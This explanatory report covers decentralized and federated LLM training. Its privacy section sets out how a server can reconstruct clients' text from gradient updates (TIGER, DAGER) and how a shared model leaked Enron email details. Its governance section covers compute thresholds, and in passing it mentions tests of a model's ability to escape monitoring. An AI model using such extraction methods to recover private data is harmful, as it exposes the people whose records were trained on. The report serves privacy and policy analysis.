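Flower Labs' *Leading Decentralized LLM Research* also lists MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI. MedPerf uses federated evaluation, in which the developer sends a finished model to hospitals, and the hospitals run it on their own patients' data and return the scores. This can show that a model works well in one hospital and badly in another. But the model isn't trained on that data, so MedPerf can't show whether training across hospitals produces a better model than training at one.

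### What a model update can reveal

A client's update depends on its data, and sometimes the dependence is simple enough to reverse. Suppose a layer multiplies a word's embedding, z = (1, 2, 0), by a weight matrix with two columns. Training also produces a vector g, which shows how the error changes with the layer's two outputs. Let g = (3, −1). The gradient for the weights is then

zᵀg = [3, −1; 6, −2; 0, 0]

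where semicolons separate the rows. Its columns are (3, 6, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), both multiples of z. A server that receives this gradient learns the direction of the embedding, and can look for a word in the vocabulary that matches it.

With more words in the batch, each column becomes a mixture of their embeddings, but the server can still work out the space these mixtures occupy. If the batch has fewer words than an embedding has dimensions, most of the vocabulary falls outside that space, so the server can rule those words out.

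*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to reconstruct passages of Wikipedia text. It assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but studies the updates it receives. An earlier attack, DAGER, checks candidate words one by one, and small errors in the gradient can make it reject the right ones. TIGER instead gradually adjusts trial embeddings until they are as close as possible to the space the gradient reveals.

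On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the two attacks did about equally well without any defence. With noise added to the gradients, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER still scored above 70% on ROUGE-1 at noise levels of up to 0.001. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of individual words regardless of order, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences were recovered intact. On a smaller model that reads text in both directions, TIGER reached 60% with batches of up to 16 passages.

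These attacks use a gradient from a single batch. In most real systems, clients train for many steps before sending an update, which combines the effects of many batches. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that this makes reconstruction much harder. Photon's clients took 500 steps per round in its billion-parameter runs, so TIGER's results don't directly apply to them.

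A dishonest server could send clients a model designed to make their data easier to extract. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that, before training, clients run statistical checks on the parameters they receive, and argues that with these checks such attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. The checks do not protect against a server that sends a normal model and analyses what clients send back.

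Even if nobody can read the updates, the finished model may have memorised some of its training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with four clients fine-tuning Llama models on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. One client was the attacker and could see the shared model after each of the 60 rounds, but not the other clients' updates. Each client trained on each of its emails only once, which should have limited memorisation.

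When the team gave the shared model the first 80% of an email, it occasionally completed the rest almost word for word. In the last ten rounds, this happened with 1.5% of the emails for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Among the 30% of samples that the 8-billion-parameter model reconstructed best, it reproduced 44 of 118 personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. After only three rounds, the figure was 14 of 84.

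The 37% figure applies only to the best reconstructions, and an attacker will rarely have four-fifths of a private email to start with. A model trained centrally on the same emails could memorise them too, but federated training also lets participants compare versions of the model, because they see a new one after every round. In a test where the model wrote without a prompt, comparing successive versions increased the leakage by about 10%.

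### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Suppose two hospitals want to send the numbers 5 and 7. They agree on a random number, say 100, which the server doesn't know. The first adds it and sends 105, and the second subtracts it and sends −93. The server adds the two messages and gets the total, 12, without learning either hospital's number. Larger systems do this with a different random number for every pair of clients and every parameter.

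The method needs extra messages and a way to recover the total when a client drops out and leaves its random numbers uncancelled. It also stops the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of tampering, and the EDPS lists such inspection among the defences against poisoned data. The method protects little when there are very few clients. If there are only two, either one can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. It also can't prevent the finished model from memorising text.

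Differential privacy addresses memorisation by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. The system caps the size of each record's contribution and adds random noise. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, adding one patient's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. An attacker who studies the model therefore learns very little about whether that patient took part. Developers can also apply the guarantee to a client's whole dataset, which requires more noise.

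If the server adds the noise after averaging, the final model is protected but the server still sees the original updates. Clients that add the noise before sending their updates don't have to trust the server, but the combined noise is usually greater.

That noise makes learning harder. Guo and colleagues tried four noise levels with the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Differential privacy reduced the leakage considerably, but the models fitted their training data less well. Lowering the noise multiplier from 0.2 to 0.01 improved the fit and increased the leakage again. TIGER's success against noisy gradients does not prove that differential privacy fails, because a given amount of noise protects strongly only when combined with a suitable cap and a limited number of rounds.

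A basic Flower project uses neither protection. In the 20-line sample that Roth and colleagues reproduced, the ClientApp simply returns its trained parameters. Encrypting the connection, as Flower Labs advises, keeps outsiders from reading the parameters in transit, but the server decrypts them on arrival. Photon's clients can add noise to an update before sending it, but this too is optional. Lane's Cambridge group has also tried differential privacy on language models of 75 to 250 million parameters, much smaller than the models Flower Labs now promotes.

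On SuperGrid, where Flower Labs runs the server for its customers, the company also offers confidential computing. The server processes the updates in a sealed part of the hardware, which is meant to keep out even the server's operator. Beutel told The Innovator that customers can also verify cryptographically that the right program is running, and that this would allow competitors or even rival states to work together. Like secure aggregation, confidential computing hides the updates but does not address what the finished model has memorised.

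### How regulators and Flower Labs describe the risk

Announcing the FlowerTune leaderboard, Gao wrote that federated fine-tuning improves models "without sharing raw data, thus protecting privacy". The later paper also describes collaboration on sensitive data "without compromising privacy", but its experiments measured accuracy, traffic and memory use and did not test for leakage.

The EDPS is more cautious. It agrees that sharing updates is less risky than sharing the data itself, and that a breach is unlikely to expose everything when there is no central store. It also expects that reconstructing the data would be difficult and recover only a fraction of it. But it warns organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous, and advises them to assess each system individually and inform people of the risks. Its document describes the technology and isn't an official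 policy position.

British guidance is similar. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a post on a UK government blog, advises organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from a single client's update or from changes in the model over time. It advises those that find a risk to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies.

The regulators' account fits the experiments better than Gao's inference. Keeping records in place avoids copying them to a central store, which is a benefit, but whether the updates are safe to share depends on the size of the batches, the number of local steps, the number of clients and the protections in use. The founders are aware of this. Lane listed "realizing privacy opportunities" among the open questions, and Kahn's article on the company mentions that attackers can sometimes extract training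 data. The article adds that techniques such as differential privacy can make the data "truly non-discoverable". This overstates the protection, because differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn but doesn't reduce it to zero.

### Flower Intelligence

Flower Labs also has a product that protects data when people use a model. The company announced a preview in *Flower Intelligence*, ahead of a full launch planned for 26 March 2025. App developers can use the product to run open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek directly on a phone or computer. A user's emails can stay on the device while the model summarises them, and the app still works without a network connection.

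Some devices are too old or too small to run the model an app needs. The platform then sends the request to Flower Confidential Remote Compute, a private cloud service, but only if the user allows it. Once the request leaves the device, its privacy depends on how well that service is secured.

The first prominent user was Mozilla Thunderbird, an email program with 20 million users, which planned to build a feature called Thunderbird Assist on the platform. Ryan Sipes, who runs Thunderbird, said its users expect privacy from every feature. Mozilla had a financial interest in Flower Labs, because its venture fund had invested in the company the year before.

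None of this involves federated learning. In the preview, the models answered requests but were not trained on them, so there were no updates to send or intercept. Flower Labs planned to add fine-tuning and even pre-training on sensitive data later.

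## What does decentralized training mean for compute governance?

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI often start with the computers that train it. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but chips are physical goods that officials can count, track and withhold. Sastry and colleagues (2024) set out the case for this approach, called compute governance. Only a few firms make the most advanced hardware, and the largest models need so many chips that their data centres are hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is enough for about 80,000 households.

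Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, is also a rough guide to how capable a model will be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, used the same threshold, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

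These thresholds are hard to set well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, and Sacks argued that the rules would burden small developers most.

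The AI Act counts all the compute used to train a model, so splitting a run between sites doesn't exempt it, but does make the total harder to check. Inspectors can look for very large data centres, and cloud companies can notice customers who rent thousands of chips, but both methods work best when most of a run takes place in one location or with one provider. Shutting down a dangerous run also requires knowing where it is and who controls it. Export controls depend less on location because they restrict who can buy the chips.

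### How large are the decentralized runs?

For each token of text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A run's compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

In March 2026, the startup Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about 5% of the EU threshold. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) called it the largest collaborative training run over the internet up to that time and compared it with earlier models from two other startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

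| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Who could take part | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6.0 × 10²² | 1/167 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/35 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 | 67.1% |

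Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest earlier runs at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so Covenant-72B may not have used much more compute than they did. Flower Labs' 7-billion-parameter Photon model is far smaller. Its 32 H100 chips would have performed about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold, if they had run at full theoretical speed for the 96 hours that Sani and colleagues calculated, but they ran much more slowly.

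Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but a home computer was not enough, because Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, a type of chip made for data centres. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round. Because entry was open, a program called a validator tested a sample of the participants' updates to see whether they improved the model. It penalised participants whose updates improved the model more on random text than on their assigned text, since that suggested they had copied someone else's work.

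Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The method, SparseLoCo, builds on DiLoCo but sends far less data. From every block of 4,096 numbers, it sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per number. Most of what a participant leaves out carries over to later rounds.

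The resulting model is about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B scores slightly higher on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta trained its model on nearly twice as many tokens. But the training text also differed, and Covenant AI added instructions and other selected material near the end of pre-training, so we can't determine from this comparison how much decentralization reduced performance.

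All three models in the table were pre-trained across sites. Fine-tuning is easier to spread out, and it can start from a much stronger model. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing model, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems for the model to learn from, using four times as much compute as the training itself. These machines didn't need to exchange gradients. Kryś and colleagues mention a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the decentralized set-up may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in a centralized setting.

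### How quickly could they catch up?

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. The largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

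Decentralized runs could pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP much sooner. If their compute grows 20-fold a year, a run would reach it in spring 2027, about a year after Covenant-72B. But recent growth looks slower. The compute in the table grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1's technical report in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would cross the threshold in early 2028, and decentralized runs would not be gaining on the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the 20-fold rate.

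Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP with decentralized training does not require an enormous number of chips. Covenant-72B's published settings imply about 5,500 rounds, or some 80 days without interruptions. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, the project would have needed around 350 participants per round, with about 2,800 B200s between them. It would probably have needed more, because these methods become less efficient as participants are added. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the compute.

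Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The difficulty is persuading the owners of the rest to contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. But Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so a network of the same size would probably achieve less.

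### Does decentralized training weaken oversight?

Large AI companies also train across several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Such a run would be fairly easy to oversee because every site would use a very large amount of electricity and one company would control them all.

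Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes the computers and no central party coordinates them. They worry more about decentralised runs. If many small providers each host part of a run, they might all be unaware that the whole run is large enough to fall under the rules. If the participants coordinate directly with each other, a government might also have nobody it could order to stop.

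As of July 2025, no training system was fully decentralized in this sense, and Covenant-72B wasn't either. Its validator chose which updates to include, and all participants stored their updates with one company, Cloudflare. The project's developers also changed the learning rate when progress stalled. A government that wanted to intervene could have approached the developers, the storage company or the owners of the B200s.

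*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the work of Mueller, who takes the most sceptical position. Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic. The training runs so far don't support such a sweeping conclusion. Covenant-72B used advanced chips from a single manufacturer, and a frontier model would need far more of them. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, since training across sites changes how developers can combine chips but doesn't reduce the number they need.

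*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic about the long term, warning that large runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. That is possible, but it depends on growth the projects have not yet achieved.

### Will decentralized models matter if they trail the frontier?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, commented on Flower Labs and Vana's Collective-1 in the WIRED article *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025). She thought the approach would probably struggle to keep up with the frontier but could suit developers close behind it.

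The runs since then fit the first half of this prediction. In 2026, the largest of them produced a model that performs about as well as a centralized model from 2023, a lag of about three years. Kryś and colleagues also point out that big companies can adopt any improvement in decentralized training and have more chips to use it on.

Models that trail the frontier can still matter to regulators. Covenant AI released its model's weights under a permissive licence, and nobody can recall them now. Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced through large data centres can't reliably cover models small enough to train without one. As decentralized runs grow, more models will fall into this group. How much that matters depends on what such models can do, and on whether defences against misuse have improved by the time they appear.

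### Is it safer to spread control?

Flower Labs' founders and Vana both want to spread control of AI more widely. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, has similar aims. Its *Project Tapestry* proposes that institutions in different countries train a model together and then each adapt it for their own use. Flower Labs belongs to the consortium, whose chief science adviser is Yann LeCun.

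The AI Alliance argues mainly for sovereignty and local control, and doesn't present the project as a safety measure. Kryś and colleagues do make a safety argument. If a few companies or states controlled the most powerful AI, everyone else could lose economic and political influence, and collectively owned models might help prevent this. But spreading capabilities this way would also make it harder to stop someone from misusing a model, so whether it improves safety overall depends on which danger is greater.

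Tapestry's early results are modest. By September 2026, organisations in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models at four sites by exchanging only the weights. When they merged their models half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. DeepMind's researchers had found DiLoCo much less sensitive to the time between exchanges. Because the sites had unequal hardware, the Indian site finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian one. However, local training continued when another site disconnected.

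The consortium also tried to adapt models to different cultures. Further training on local material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This weakens the project's case, since participants want models that reflect their own priorities. The AI Alliance published the negative result and made it a subject of the project's next stage.

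Contributing to a run doesn't necessarily give participants control over it. The people who supplied Covenant-72B's chips could join and leave freely, but the developers chose the design, the training text and the settings. Tapestry's plan combines "decentralized contribution" with "centralized technical integration" and a governance system that all members trust. That could spread control if members have real votes on what to train and release, but the consortium was still setting up its governance and legal framework in September 2026. It planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of the year. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it had enough money, data and compute.

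### Other ways to oversee training

Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, monitor for suspicious workloads and share information with each other. Sharing matters most when a training run is split across providers, because a provider that sees only its own part may not recognise the whole run. They thought work on such systems was moving too slowly.

Governments could also restrict networking equipment. Controls on the connections between sites would probably do little, since Covenant-72B's participants exchanged small updates over ordinary internet links. But inside each site, eight GPUs had to work closely together. This evidence better supports the proposal by Kryś and colleagues to consider controls on the equipment that links chips within a machine and on the speed of the chips' memory.

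Another option is to audit companies rather than individual data centres. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing work, including the GPU-hours and purpose of each job. They believe robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, not to find decentralized runs, but it would cover a company's data centres wherever they were. It would be much less useful against an open network whose participants don't all belong to one company.

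### Falling compute requirements are a separate problem

Better algorithms can also undermine compute thresholds, even if all training takes place in one building. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published new data on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover these models, even without any attempt to evade it.

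*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the important figure is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov's point is fair, but that figure will also fall as algorithms improve.

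The two problems make each other worse. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, much less than the 1,000-fold gap Epoch AI estimated for earlier runs. But decentralized projects can't close the gap with compute alone, because they don't have Anthropic's methods. If those methods spread, a network of the same size could train a much better model.

Tracking chips across sites helps with split runs but not with a small, efficient run in one data centre. To catch the latter, regulators could measure what models can do or lower their thresholds, which would bring in many more models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this, partly because reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing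 its pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning is also relatively easy to spread across sites, so a limit on pre-training alone would miss an important part of decentralized training. Anthropic instead favours using independent evaluators and several tests, including tests of a model's capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring.

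### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model?

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", which is broadly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is Covenant AI, which ran the project and published the model. It is less clear what duties the people who contributed chips would have. The developers can't give an exact number of contributors because they counted blockchain identities, which can pass from one person to another.

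In federated learning, a coordinator may be responsible for a model without being able to see the data it was trained on or, with secure aggregation, even the individual updates. On SuperGrid, Flower Labs runs the server but the customer would normally release the model, so the company best placed to stop a run might not be the one responsible for the result. A consortium such as Tapestry could avoid some of this confusion by naming one legal entity as the provider and agreeing in advance who can halt training.

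Flower Labs does not appear to have taken a public position on compute thresholds, reporting rules or the duties of companies that host such runs. It also has not stated the size of Endeavor, its most capable model, so outsiders can't estimate how close that model comes to the EU threshold.
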